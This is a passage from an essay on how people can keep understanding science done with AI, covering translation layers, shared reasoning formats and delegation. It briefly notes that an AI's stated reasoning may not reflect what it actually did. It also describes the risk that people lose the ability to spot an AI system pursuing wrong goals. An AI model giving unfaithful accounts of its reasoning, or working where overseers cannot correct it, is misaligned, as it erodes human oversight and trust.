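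Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* likewise calls for AI that helps people devise new concepts. It argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly without ever discovering radio. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) suggests turning scientific aims such as understanding and curiosity into goals that a computer can pursue, without tying them to human standards. That might produce better artificial scientists, but a translation layer would need a human standard, because a machine could meet a non-human one without any person understanding the result.

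The main danger is that people will believe clear but wrong explanations. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns that AI tools can make scientists think they understand more than they do. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for reviewing research reported high trust in its summaries without further checking, even though the system made them stop at checkpoints. A translation layer would therefore need tests of whether people can apply its explanations to new cases, as Schut and colleagues tested grandmasters on new puzzles.

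Some researchers propose that people and AI systems set out their reasoning in a shared format. In Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues' *Rationalize* (2026), both sides state their purposes, assumptions, evidence, inferences and expected consequences. They also take paired roles. For example, a person might act as judge while the AI, as advocate, presents the evidence and the alternatives. The person can then say which assumption is wrong or what evidence is missing, instead of just rejecting an answer. *Alignment Games* offers similar ways to repair misunderstandings. The person who wanted the poster could tell the AI that the amount of text matters more than the colours, or that the poster should look like a children's museum display and not a birthday invitation.

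These formats are still mostly ideas. Dasgupta and colleagues present a conceptual framework and a research agenda. Subramonyam and colleagues compared their categories with problems reported in earlier systems and worked through examples in teaching materials, creative coding and essay writing. Neither group has shown that teams using its format make better decisions. The AI may also not have relied on an assumption it states, just as Claude didn't carry the 1. Subramonyam and colleagues allow for this by treating the AI's stated interpretation as a working description, not a view of its internal state. The formats look useful where people and AI systems mean different things by the same words, but people can't use them to state a concept they don't have.

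### Accepting delegation

People could also let AI systems do whatever they do better than people, whether or not anyone can follow their reasoning. Insisting on a human role that adds nothing can harm others who depend on the result. Anthropic's experiment is a small example, since human approval would have interrupted every session many times and added very little to the automated check. People who wanted to understand the work could still study it afterwards.

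The main drawback of delegation is that it may be hard to reverse. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes how software teams build up "cognitive debt" as they lose shared understanding of what they are making. The debt is hard to notice because relying on AI makes people more confident, so a team may think it understands its system better than it does. If an AI system's goals later turned out to be wrong, few people might be able to recognise the problem or take over the work. Employers could reduce this risk by paying some experts to keep up with the work even when nobody needs their help, which would give Gowers part of the explanation he is looking for.
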